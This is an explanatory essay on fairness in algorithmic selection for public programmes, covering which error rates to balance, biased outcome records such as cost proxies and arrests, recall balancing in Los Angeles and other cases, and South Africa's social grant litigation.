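Two further harms can occur even when every selection is correct. First, some struggling pupils may suffer more from the label than they gain from the teaching. They are true positives and count as successes in recall, so no balance between groups will reveal the harm. The school would have to ask the pupils or make the programme less conspicuous. Second, stigma may spread to people whom the system never selected. If half of one ethnic group goes to the separate room and a third of another does, classmates may draw conclusions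 about everyone in the first group. That harm depends on the selection rate rather than on whether the selections are correct, which is a reason to consider selection-rate parity.

Filling in the cells also shows when the decision itself needs to change. If false positives harm patients only because treatment follows automatically, a second test before treatment may protect them better than any adjustment between groups.

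### Who should answer the questions

Which error seems worse depends on who is answering. In Ghani and colleagues' diabetes example, a programme administrator thinks it much worse to spend resources on people without need than to miss someone in need, and so chooses the false positive rate. A patient with the opposite view chooses the false negative rate. The organisers call the tree a starting point for a conversation between technical experts, policymakers and the people affected.

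Amsterdam recommends that data scientists and decision-makers meet a representative sample of the people affected and show them simulated results with different numbers in the four cells. This is sensible, since few people can say in the abstract whether they prefer equal recall or equal precision. Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree?* describes a pilot version of the tree from Carnegie Mellon University that is also meant for community members. Anyone who can't answer a question follows one option to the end, then goes back, follows the other and ranks the two resulting conditions.

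People affected by these decisions know things that an administrator may not, such as whether an investigation stops their rent money or whether neighbours notice a social worker's visits, so the cells should include their testimony. Whether they should also choose the fairness condition is a separate question. Researchers have mostly studied the choice of condition.

### What people choose when researchers ask them

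In the best-known early experiment, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about skin cancer. Each participant answered up to 20 questions. Each question showed ten invented people, with their sex, race and true outcome, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. The participant said which algorithm was more discriminatory, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to find which fairness condition best matched the answers.

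Selection-rate parity matched 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, while no other condition matched more than 4%. The researchers had expected people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. The Amsterdam handbook cites this study when it says that selection-rate parity comes closest to how people perceive fairness.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The main experiment tested four conditions but left out equal false positive rates, the obvious candidate for a punitive decision. When the researchers removed selection-rate parity and added other conditions, they could not confidently match most participants to any of them. In a smaller trial, where an interface showed the relevant rates for each group, selection-rate parity matched 17 of 20 people for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer. In a picture of ten people, differences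 in selection rates are also easier to see than differences in error rates. The participants were younger and more liberal than the American population and had no personal stake in the result. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) concludes that fuller studies should account for participants' stakes, life experiences, political views and expertise.

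The more recent *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) recruited fewer people but took much more time, spending nearly two hours with each of 30 people without AI expertise. Participants examined a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad, based on a German data set with 20 features. They chose the features on which the model should not discriminate, picked a fairness measure for each, and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. The analysis covers 26 participants and leaves out four who were concerned with which information the model should use to judge whether someone could afford a loan.

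Twenty of the 26 participants used different measures for different features. One used four measures for four features, including equal opportunity for foreign workers and conditional parity for gender. Across 128 pairings of a feature with a measure, the most common choices were counterfactual fairness (31), a measure of the participant's own design (28) and equal opportunity (20). Nobody chose selection-rate parity. Participants also looked beyond legally protected traits, and 15 wanted to check whether the model discriminated based on whether an applicant had a telephone.

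The participants' average tolerance was 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign workers and others, and 6% for counterfactual fairness by age, stricter than the 10% or 20% that experts often allow. Ten participants changed their priorities among the features during the session, and nine said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand.

Most participants in one study favoured selection-rate parity, while none in the other chose it. The studies differed in both subject and task. Srivastava and colleagues inferred a preference from quick comparisons of groups, whereas Luo and colleagues explained each measure, with its strengths and limitations, and also offered measures that compare individuals. Luo and colleagues had 26 participants, mostly young and recruited locally, so their results cannot establish what the public wants. They do show that people who have time to think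 may reject the usual practice of applying one measure to every protected attribute.

Preferences can also change when the same choice concerns a rule instead of a person. Munguia Gomez (2023), in *Fairness and Merit in the Selection of Advantaged and Disadvantaged Applicants*, surveyed 190 people at a national conference on college admissions, nearly all with experience in an admissions department. Given the same information each time, they chose between two applicants who differed only in test score and household income, and between two policies that would typically admit applicants like these. Of those who chose between applicants first, 70% picked the richer applicant with the higher score, while only 37% of those who chose between policies first picked the policy that favoured such applicants. About 40% of the respondents contradicted their first choice when they made the second moments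 later.

Munguia Gomez's explanation is that people use two standards of fairness. They ask what each person deserves when they judge individuals, but think more about the overall distribution when they judge a policy. In a later experiment, the gap narrowed when participants learned about both standards and heard that their individual decisions should serve the institution's priority of a fair overall distribution. A fairness condition is a policy, so officials may sincerely endorse it and still override it when they compare two people's files. An agency that consults people only about rules, or only about cases, will learn about only one of their two standards.

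Such studies can reveal harms that designers overlooked, traits that should be audited, and fairness conditions that the people affected would find hard to accept. They cannot make incompatible conditions compatible. A vote also cannot establish that the recorded outcomes are accurate, or that a harm is acceptable when most of the voters will never suffer it.

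## Checking whether the recorded outcome can be trusted

Balance among actual positives and balance among actual negatives both use the recorded outcome to determine who counts as positive or negative. If the record is wrong more often in one group than in another, a system can pass either test while treating the groups unequally.

Suppose the running example is a grant programme and the record for Group A is accurate. In Group B, 375 people need help, but the data show only 250 of them as needing it. The system treats the other 125 like everyone else recorded as not in need and selects 20% of them, or 25 people.

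| Group B | According to the record | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 250 | 375 |
| – selected | 200 | 225 |
| – passed over | 50 | 150 |
| People not in need | 750 | 625 |
| – selected | 150 | 125 |
| – passed over | 600 | 500 |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |

An auditor who relies on the record finds a recall of 80% in both groups, but a person in need actually has an 80% chance of a grant in Group A and a 60% chance in Group B. The false positive rate is still 20%, so this error disrupts only the balance among actual positives. Recording actual negatives as positives can hide false positives. If 50 of Group B's 250 recorded fraudsters were honest, and the system selected 80% of those 50 for investigation, the auditor would count 40 wrongly investigated people as correct selections.

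Errors that affect both groups alike distort the comparison less. If the record also missed a third of the people in need in Group A, and the system selected 20% of those missed people, true recall would be 60% in both groups. An auditor therefore needs to know how the errors differ between groups, which depends on how they arose.

### A proxy that measures the wrong thing

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with their medical records and costs. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment.

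The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for need. But at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This gap arose because, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers attribute the lower spending to barriers such as poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

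Tests against the recorded outcome did not reveal this problem, because the scores predicted costs about equally well for both races. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A sick patient who had received little care had low recorded costs, so passing over that patient counted as correct.

The researchers then trained three models on the same data, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Doctors who reviewed the original algorithm's suggestions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

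Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) mistakenly attributes the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it is right that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen its target can certify the wrong objective. Universities face a similar problem when they use test scores to stand for ability.

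### Biased judgement and enforcement

A record can be about the right fact and still be biased if the people who create it treat groups differently. Lum and Shah (2019), in *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, evaluated a tool that screens defendants for supervised release before trial. The tool predicts whether police will re-arrest a defendant for a felony, as a proxy for whether the defendant will commit a serious crime.

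Lum and Shah illustrate the danger with an invented case. Half of Black defendants and half of white defendants reoffend, but police catch all of the Black reoffenders and only half of the white ones. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly would flag 50% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants. Measured against the record, it makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equalized odds and precision parity even though it flags every Black reoffender and only half of the white reoffenders.

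The tool's real data came from arrests in the first half of 2009, when New York police heavily used "stop, question and frisk". A court later found that they had applied the practice in a racially discriminatory way. About 30% of the felony arrests were for drug crimes. Manhattan had 4.51 felony drug arrests per 1,000 Black residents and 0.29 per 1,000 white residents. Lum and Shah caution that drug activity may also have differed between the groups, and that the data do not show which arrests began with a stop.

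In their results, white defendants had a lower re-arrest rate than Black and Hispanic defendants in every risk category except the lowest. If re-arrest is a fair measure of crime, the tool understated the risk from Black and Hispanic defendants relative to white defendants. But it may not have done so if police were quicker to arrest Black and Hispanic people for the same conduct. Labels from past welfare investigations in Amsterdam have caused a similar dispute.

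### Outcomes seen after only one decision

A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, courts can observe pretrial re-arrest only among defendants they release. Lum and Shah had outcomes for 47,370 of 92,004 defendants.

If the running example were a lending programme, the bank would see 400 repayments from 500 borrowers in Group A and 200 from 350 in Group B. It could calculate precision but not recall, which could be anywhere from 44% to 100% in Group A and from 24% to 100% in Group B, depending on how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

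Testing a new model only on past borrowers does not solve this. Suppose loan officers used to accept women only if their finances were excellent. The data would then contain few women with ordinary finances, and the test would reveal little about how the model treats them.

A decision can also change the outcome. Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, discuss people who will reoffend only if a judge sends them to prison. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would commit no crime if left free, and 40 of each 100 would reoffend after prison. A court imprisons those 40 in one group and nobody in the other. All 40 then reoffend and are recorded as actual positives, so the false positive rate among these people is zero in both groups. Yet in one group, the court imprisoned 40% of the people who would have committed no crime if left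 free.

Blandin and Kash propose counting someone as qualified if some available decision would have been good for both that person and the decision-maker. All 100 people in each group would then count as qualified, and the imbalance would be visible. This is difficult because it requires estimating what would have happened under a decision that nobody made.

### Two assumptions about what the data hide

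Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish what a decision-maker can observe from the "construct", the underlying trait that should determine the decision. Since nobody can observe the construct directly, a claim that a system is fair depends on an assumption about it. They describe two:

- "What you see is what you get": the data show people essentially as they are.
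- "We're all equal": the groups have almost the same distribution of the underlying trait, whatever the data show.

If we assume the data are accurate, a system can rely on them to treat similar people similarly. It should give each group a similar distribution of decisions if we assume the groups are equal.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, connect these assumptions to particular fairness conditions. They want a condition that prevents "disparity amplification", where the gap in selection rates exceeds the gap in the underlying trait, but still permits a perfect predictor. Equalized odds meets both requirements if the data are accurate, and selection-rate parity meets them if the groups are equal in the underlying trait. Precision parity, even in the stronger form that also covers rejected people, allows a system to select almost everyone in one group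 and almost nobody in the other.

A wrong assumption about whether the groups truly differ can limit accuracy or leave an unjustified gap in selection rates. Yeom and Tschantz prove that if the groups truly differ by d, a system with selection-rate parity can have an average accuracy across the two groups of at most 1 − d/2. In the running example, d is 0.25 if the record is right, so the limit is 87.5%. If the groups are actually equal, the system's 15-point gap in selection rates has no justification, even though the system satisfies equalized odds according to the record.

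Friedler and colleagues note that "we're all equal" can be a moral claim as well as a factual one. Someone may accept that groups differ in school achievement but believe the decision should ignore differences caused by the quality of neighbourhood schools. Evidence about achievement can refute the factual claim but not the moral one. They add that a biased record does not prove that the groups are equal, because bias can exaggerate a difference that is partly real.

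### Correcting or testing the record

The most direct remedy is to choose a better target for the algorithm to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the algorithm's manufacturer, which had confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Replacing cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. A count of diagnosed conditions is still imperfect, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

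Random checks can supply missing outcomes. If the agency in the grant example fully assessed 100 randomly chosen people from Group B's 750 recorded negatives, it would expect to find about 17 in need. That would expose the fault in the record, although 17 is too few to show reliably how often the system selects people in need. A bank can approve a few applicants at random and see who repays. Random checks are harder to justify when they mean investigating honest people or releasing defendants who may be dangerous. The assessor must also be independent, because one who shares the original bias will repeat it.

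When the record can't be checked, a sensitivity analysis shows how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. If the record misses 125 people in need in Group B, the group's true recall is between 53%, if the system selects none of them, and 87%, if it selects them all. Yeom and Tschantz offer another test, which uses α for the share of the recorded gap in base rates that is real. The gap in selection rates should be no larger than α times the recorded gap. In the running example these gaps are 15 and 25 points, so the system passes if α is at least 0.6. Including the 125 missed people, 375 people in Group B are in need, which makes the real gap 12.5 points and α 0.5, so the system fails. The test depends only on the size of the gap, so a lottery would pass it by selecting both groups at the same rate.

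### Estimating the decision each person deserved

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, propose a statistical correction for biased past decisions. They define the "desert decision" as the one a person deserved given their actions, efforts or abilities, and they train a model to predict it instead of the decision the person received. Since no data set contains desert decisions, the method relies on three assumptions:

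- Among people with the same relevant characteristics, those in each group are equally likely to deserve a favourable decision.
- Unfairness runs in one direction. The disadvantaged group gets no undeserved favourable decisions, and the advantaged group gets no undeserved refusals.
- Some additional fact helps to predict what people deserve but does not affect how unfairly decision-makers treat them.

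For example, suppose the additional fact is whether an applicant has a strong or a weak CV. In the disadvantaged group, employers accept 30% of strong applicants and 15% of weak ones. By assumption, discrimination blocks the same share of deserving applicants among strong and weak applicants, so strong applicants must deserve acceptance twice as often as weak ones. In the advantaged group, employers refuse 45% of strong applicants and 67.5% of weak ones, so strong applicants must deserve refusal two thirds as often as weak ones. Both ratios hold only if 50% of strong applicants and 25% of weak applicants deserve acceptance. Employers therefore turn away 40% of the deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group.

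Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented CVs and assigned the names at random. Differences in qualifications therefore could not explain the gap in callback rates, which were 9.65% for white-sounding names and 6.45% for Black-sounding names. Zhang and colleagues used the quality of the CV as the additional fact and estimated that 1.6% of the decisions differed from what the applicant deserved. A standard model trained on the employers' decisions rejected 65% of the CVs with Black-sounding names that Zhang and colleagues' model would call back, and a model with a fairness constraint rejected 51%.

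The estimates can be wrong if the assumptions fail. An employer who discriminates less against outstanding applicants would violate the third assumption. The researchers ran simulations that violated the second, in which a tenth of the deserving people in the advantaged group were refused and a tenth of the undeserving people in the disadvantaged group were accepted. The method's 95% confidence intervals then contained the true amount of unfairness only about 84% of the time. The method also doesn't correct for earlier discrimination that affected the relevant characteristics. If such discrimination left an applicant with less experience, the model treats the resulting disadvantage as deserved. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the assumptions to see how much the results change, and they provide formulas for doing so.

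### When distrust favours selection-rate parity

Distrust of the record is a reason to choose selection-rate parity when there are independent reasons to think the groups are equal in the relevant trait, or a moral argument for treating them as equal. Lum and Shah's hypothetical example is a clear case, since both groups of defendants reoffend at the same rate and policing causes the entire recorded difference. The case for parity is stronger if nobody can correct the record soon and a mistaken selection does little harm.

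If the groups probably do differ, distrust of the recorded outcome is a reason to find a better measure. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.2. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off for automatic enrolment. An auditor who tested for selection-rate parity would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, and imposing parity would have reduced their share of the places.

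Parity can also be a poor remedy when it moves selections towards the group that the record undercounts. In the grant example, parity could mean selecting 150 more people from Group B. If the agency chose them at random from the 650 it had passed over, about 35 would need help. True recall in Group B would rise from 60% to 69%, still below Group A's 80%. The other 115 or so new grants would go to people who did not need them.

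## Allocating help among people who need it

In a benefit programme, the harmful error is passing over someone who needs help, so balance among actual positives is usually the condition to use. It gives a woman in need and a man in need the same chance of getting help.

Other conditions do less for people in need. Precision parity allows recall to differ greatly between groups, and selection-rate parity tends to give people in need a smaller chance of help if they belong to the group with more need. Balance among actual negatives equalises only the chance that people who don't need a grant will receive one.

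How much a programme owes each person depends on how many people it can serve. If the law entitles everyone who qualifies to a payment, each person wrongly refused has a complaint, and the agency should aim for recall near 100% in every group. But if an agency has only a few places for thousands of people, most people in need will miss out whatever it does, so it can only decide how to share the places.

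### Los Angeles: 150 places for 18,374 people

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office handles misdemeanours, or minor crimes. Some defendants return repeatedly, often because of homelessness, addiction or mental illness. The office set up a unit to offer them social services instead of ordinary sentences, for example through a conditional plea agreement. Preparing a plan for these services takes a lot of staff time, and cases often end very soon after booking. The unit therefore wanted to prepare plans in advance for the people most likely to return.

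In *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) describe the model they built to choose these people. They considered the 415,614 people who, as of 1 January 2017, had more than one earlier case or jail booking. The recorded outcome was a new case or booking in the next six months, which 18,374 of them (4.4%) had. The researchers took 150 plans as a reasonable workload for the unit. Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 had a new case or booking, compared with about seven expected among 150 people chosen at random.

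A false positive wastes staff time but does the person little harm, because the unit uses a plan only if that person returns. A false negative means that someone who returns has no plan. For most assistive programmes, Rodolfa and colleagues would consider either the false negative rate or the false omission rate, which is the share of actual positives among the people passed over.

With 150 places, no choice of people could balance the false omission rate. In the whole population, 4.42% of people returned. Among those the model did not select, 4.40% returned, and even if all 150 selections had been correct, the rate would have fallen only to 4.39%. Each group's false omission rate stays almost equal to its base rate, so groups with different base rates will have different false omission rates.

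The model found only 0.6% of the people who returned, but recall can be balanced at any level. Recall was 0.66% among white people and 0.81% in the group that did best, while Hispanic people's share of places was clearly smaller than their share of the people who returned. The researchers compared recall because the corresponding false negative rates, 99.34% and 99.19%, look almost identical.

### Filling each group's list

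The researchers balanced recall by taking a different number of people from each group. Their algorithm works on a past period whose outcomes are known:

1. Rank the people in each group by score, breaking ties at random.
2. Go down each list and note, at every person, what share of the group's actual positives the list has covered so far.
3. Merge the lists in order of that share, and take people from the top until the places run out.
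4. Count how many people came from each group, and use these counts as the groups' list sizes for new predictions.

The method orders the merged list by recall instead of score, so no group's recall gets far ahead of the others'. This works because recall never falls as a list gets longer. The same method would not balance precision, which can rise or fall.

Equal recall distributes help in proportion to need, but it does not close an existing gap in need. The researchers therefore offered the office another version, in which each group's recall is proportional to its base rate. In the running example, suppose an agency has 75 places and 80% of the people it would pick from either group are in need.

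| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 500 | 250 |
| Equal recall: places | 50 | 25 |
| – people in need reached | 40 (8%) | 20 (8%) |
| Proportional recall: places | 60 | 15 |
| – people in need reached | 48 (9.6%) | 12 (4.8%) |

If the help always worked, equal recall would cut the share of people in need from 50% to 46% in Group A and from 25% to 23% in Group B. Need would still be twice as common in Group A. Proportional recall would cut the shares to 45.2% and 23.8%, making need 1.9 times as common in Group A. But a person in need in Group B would then have half the chance of help that a similar person in Group A has, even though their need is just as great. Proportional recall is easier to defend when past injustice caused the higher base rate and the programme exists partly to undo that injustice. One of the Los Angeles unit's goals was to reduce existing disparities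 in criminal justice.

The office also had to decide whether to add places or redistribute them. It could keep the original 150 people and add others until every group's recall was close to 0.81%, which would take 218 plans. For proportional recall, the rate would stay at 0.66% for white people and rise to 0.80% for Hispanic people and 1.04% for Black people, which would take 228 plans. If the total stayed at 150, either version would lower precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, so the group selected would include 106 people who returned instead of 109.

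Both versions gave many more places to Hispanic people. With the total fixed, equal recall gave Black people fewer places than the original list did, while proportional recall left their number about the same. The choice between them therefore mattered a good deal to Black defendants, even though the precision was identical. There were only 109 correct selections in all, so one group's recall could have changed noticeably if a few more or fewer people had returned.

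### Four more programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, checked whether balancing recall is as cheap elsewhere. They studied four settings:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The researchers compared white people with others, and also looked at Black and Hispanic people separately.
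- San Jose, California, could not inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. The comparison was between richer and poorer neighbourhoods.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support pupils at risk of dropping out. The model chose 10,000 of about 300,000 in one region, and the comparison was between pupils who were old for their school year and the rest.
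- DonorsChoose, an American charity, lets teachers raise money for classroom projects. The researchers imagined a scheme to help 1,000 projects that might go unfunded, and compared schools by poverty.

Housing inspections burden landlords, so Aequitas uses them as an example of a punitive decision. Here the researchers considered the tenants, who suffer when the city fails to inspect a dangerous building. Equal recall protects tenants in poorer neighbourhoods, but it doesn't protect landlords from needless inspections.

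In each setting, the researchers chose a model and the groups' list sizes using one past period, then tested them on a later one. Before any adjustment, recall gaps ranged from 50% in favour of white people in Johnson County to as much as 250% in El Salvador. Every unadjusted model in a first experiment on the Johnson County data had a significant gap, so the county could not have eliminated it by picking the fairest model. Adjusting the list sizes greatly reduced the gaps, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

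Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that few correct selections are lost because these programmes serve few people. Near the top of a ranking, people just below the cut-off are almost as likely to be in need as people just above it. Replacing 50 people who each have a 70% chance of being in need with 50 who each have a 66% chance loses two correct selections on average. If the replacements had only a 30% chance, the average loss would be 20. A programme that reaches further down its list, or has much poorer information about one group, could therefore lose more. They did not test this explanation directly, although their result held at every list size they tried in Johnson County.

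Because Hispanic people made up only about 11% of the Johnson County population, the results for them varied more from one period to the next. A more complex method, which picked the best model for each group separately, did worse for them than a single model with different list sizes. It became competitive only when the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20% of the sample.

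These four cases disprove the claim that fairness always requires a large loss of accuracy, though the loss could be large in other cases. The study balanced recall for one attribute at a time, so closing a gap by race could have widened one by sex. It also measured who would be selected but did not follow people to see whether their lives improved.

### When the attribute is a reason for the decision

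In these examples, race or neighbourhood income is used only to group people for comparison. But some programmes have good reason to treat people differently by age, sex or disability. Equal recall works differently depending on whether an attribute defines who is eligible or only helps to predict who is in need.

Suppose a state pays a pension to everyone over 65. Nobody younger is an actual positive, so recall, the share of actual positives who receive the pension, is undefined for younger people and can't be compared across age groups. Selection-rate parity would require the state to pay pensions to the same share of young and old people, which would defeat the purpose. The state should leave age out of the comparison and instead check whether the pension reaches the same share of eligible women and men.

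Likewise, for disability payments, it makes sense to compare people with different disabilities, but not disabled people with everyone else, because only disabled people qualify. An assessment that concentrates on walking and lifting might approve 90% of eligible people with physical impairments but 50% of eligible people with severe depression. An auditor who put all disabled people in one group would miss this difference.

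Recall can be equal across groups even if the eligibility rule is unfair. If women qualify for a pension at 60 and men at 65, a man of 62 is an actual negative under that rule. An agency that pays everyone who qualifies has a recall of 100% for both sexes, so anyone who thinks the man deserves a pension has to challenge the rule.

South Africa's Constitutional Court set out a test for such rules in *Khosa*, a case about social assistance for non-citizens. Judge Twala (2025) quotes the test in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The state may classify people to distribute benefits, but the classification must be rationally connected to a legitimate purpose and must not be arbitrary. A minimum pension age could pass if its purpose is to support people who are too old to work. The different ages for women and men would need a separate reason.

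When an attribute only predicts need, every group contains actual positives, so equal recall applies. In the Los Angeles model, age was among the strongest predictors of return, but people of any age could return and benefit from a plan. An auditor should compare recall across age groups because a model that relies heavily on youth may miss most of the older people who return.

Using the attribute as a predictor can also help equalise recall. If sick women have lower blood levels of a disease marker than sick men, a model that ignores sex will miss a larger share of the women than of the men.

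Eligibility for cervical cancer screening depends on having a cervix. A clinic that invites everyone recorded as female uses that record as a proxy for anatomy. It will miss a transgender man who has a cervix but is recorded as male, and it may invite a woman whose cervix has been removed. The clinic should correct its definition of eligibility before it compares rates between groups.

Men can get breast cancer but rarely do, so sex predicts the disease without defining who can have it. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 women and ten of 100,000 men have the disease, and that a clinic knows nothing else about them. If it screened 80,000 women, it would reach 800 of those with cancer. Both equal recall and equalized odds would then require it to screen 80,000 men to reach eight with cancer. Since false alarms can lead to unnecessary treatment, screening so many healthy men could easily do more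 harm than good. A better rule would offer screening to anyone whose risk is high enough to justify it, including a man with a strong inherited risk.

### Testing whether language models recognise relevant differences

Treating every group alike, as some developers do to prevent discrimination, gives the wrong answer when group membership legitimately matters. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models can tell when it does. They reviewed 37 existing fairness tests and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

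Their own suite has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. Four sets concern facts, including American law. One question describes a clothing shop that bans headwear and asks which item the shop may forbid an interviewee to wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The answer is the cap, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four sets depend on values, such as whether someone should try harder to recruit Black people into an occupation that employs few of them.

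The researchers calculate two scores:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions with a real difference on which the model picks the correct group.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the same number plus the times the model distinguished between groups it should have treated alike.

Random guessing scores one third on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. A model that always picks a group, and picks the correct one whenever there is a real difference, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

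Wang and colleagues ran the tests on ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to distinguish between groups when they should not.

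Newer models have replaced all ten, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The questions also leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently, and people who reject the values behind some of the questions will dispute the answers. The effect of the instructions is the result most relevant to benefits, because an agency that tells a chatbot to ignore every protected attribute may cause it to give claimants wrong answers about a payment that depends on age or disability.

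### Objections to balancing recall

When list sizes differ, two people with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues made this objection to group-specific thresholds in pretrial detention, and it also applies to allocating help. If the Los Angeles office kept to 150 places, some people would lose a plan to others with slightly lower scores.

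Rodolfa and colleagues reply that other ways of pursuing equity make the same exchange less visibly. If an agency rejects its most accurate model for a fairer one, somebody the accurate model would have selected goes without help, although the agency had the information to recognise that person's higher risk. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts the fairer model but objects to different thresholds, though it does not answer someone who thinks the agency should always help the people at highest risk.

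A better answer to that person is that the scores reflect how much the agency knows, as well as how much people need. If its records are less informative about Hispanic defendants, fewer of those who will return get very high scores, even if the scores are calibrated. With a single cut-off, some of them go without help because the agency's information is poor. Balancing recall helps more of them, but some other people lose help. Adding places costs the agency more money, but none of the original 150 loses a plan. People with equal scores may still get different decisions, and whether the law permits this is a separate question.

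Another objection is that being selected may not help. Rodolfa and colleagues assumed, based on discussions with the office and earlier research, that the plans would benefit defendants, and they say the office should test this regularly. If the plans did harm, equal recall would spread that harm across the people who returned.

A useful programme may work better for one group than another. Suppose it reaches 40 of the 500 people in need in each of two groups, and 20 of those reached benefit in one group but only 10 in the other. Recall is 8% in both groups, even though twice as many people benefit in the first. An agency with too few places could choose at random among people with similar scores, then compare outcomes with and without help in each group. If the benefit differs between groups, the agency should first try to improve the service for the group that gains less.

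Recall is also harder to measure once a programme starts to change outcomes. In Los Angeles the office can still see who returns, because a plan takes effect only after the person has returned. In a job training scheme, the agency can't tell which of the participants who found work would have stayed unemployed without the training, so it no longer knows who the actual positives were.

Records may also miss need, as they did when a health-care algorithm used costs as a proxy for illness. Uneven policing makes arrest a poor measure of crime, but this matters less in Los Angeles than it would in sentencing, because the office wants to help people who come back into the system, and someone the police arrest unfairly still comes back. But the model cannot find people with the same troubles who have never had a case. In a programme that aimed to reach everyone in need, proportional recall would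 worsen the effect of gaps in the record, because a group with too little recorded need would have both fewer people counted as actual positives and a lower target for reaching them.

### Wrongful exclusion from a South African grant

An agency can exclude people before its system assesses them. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month to adults aged 18 to 59 with too little money to support themselves. Since April 2022, people have had to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency checks each applicant's bank account and their records in government databases, such as those for tax and unemployment insurance. By 2024, it was rejecting anyone whose account had received more than 624 rand that month.

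The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged these rules in court. They cited a research unit's 2021 estimate that out-of-date employment data caused 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people to be wrongly rejected. That is a recall of about 65%. The researchers based the estimate on the age of the data and how often people change jobs, and did not check individual applications. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges* that, on appeal, the groups cited a database error rate of 33% and said that the authorities rejected 99% of appeals.

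The bank check has a different fault. It could count a loan, or money held for somebody else, as income, the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). A person who borrowed 700 rand for food would then appear to have enough to live on.

When the April 2022 rules took effect, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The government had also lowered the income limit, so some of the people who dropped out were no longer eligible. The approval rate was about 69% both before and after the change, so an audit of that rate would have found almost no difference, even though the number of people receiving help had nearly halved. To measure recall in a programme like this, an agency needs a survey of the whole population that includes people without a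 phone or internet access.

The National Treasury argued that online applications and bank checks prevent fraud and keep money from people who do not qualify. It said that anyone who passed the bank check was clearly among the neediest, and that appeals could correct mistaken refusals. These arguments defend the system's precision, but they do not show that it reaches most of the people who qualify. The government conceded that the appeal rules, which barred applicants from submitting new evidence, were too narrow.

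Twala accepted that a large public programme needs safeguards but ruled that they must be reasonable and fair. He found that the database and bank checks were neither, and that the government was using them to keep eligible people out and save money. He also held that "income" means money a person receives regularly, so a single gift or loan does not count. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for 10.5 million, so even perfect checks could not have raised recall above 57%.

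The judgment did not depend on a difference in recall between women and men or between racial groups. The refusals would have been just as unlawful if the system had wrongly refused a third of the eligible people in every group. An agency that administers an entitlement therefore needs a minimum recall as well as equal recall between groups. It also has to track whether successful applicants are paid, since between 10% and 15% of them did not receive their money each month.

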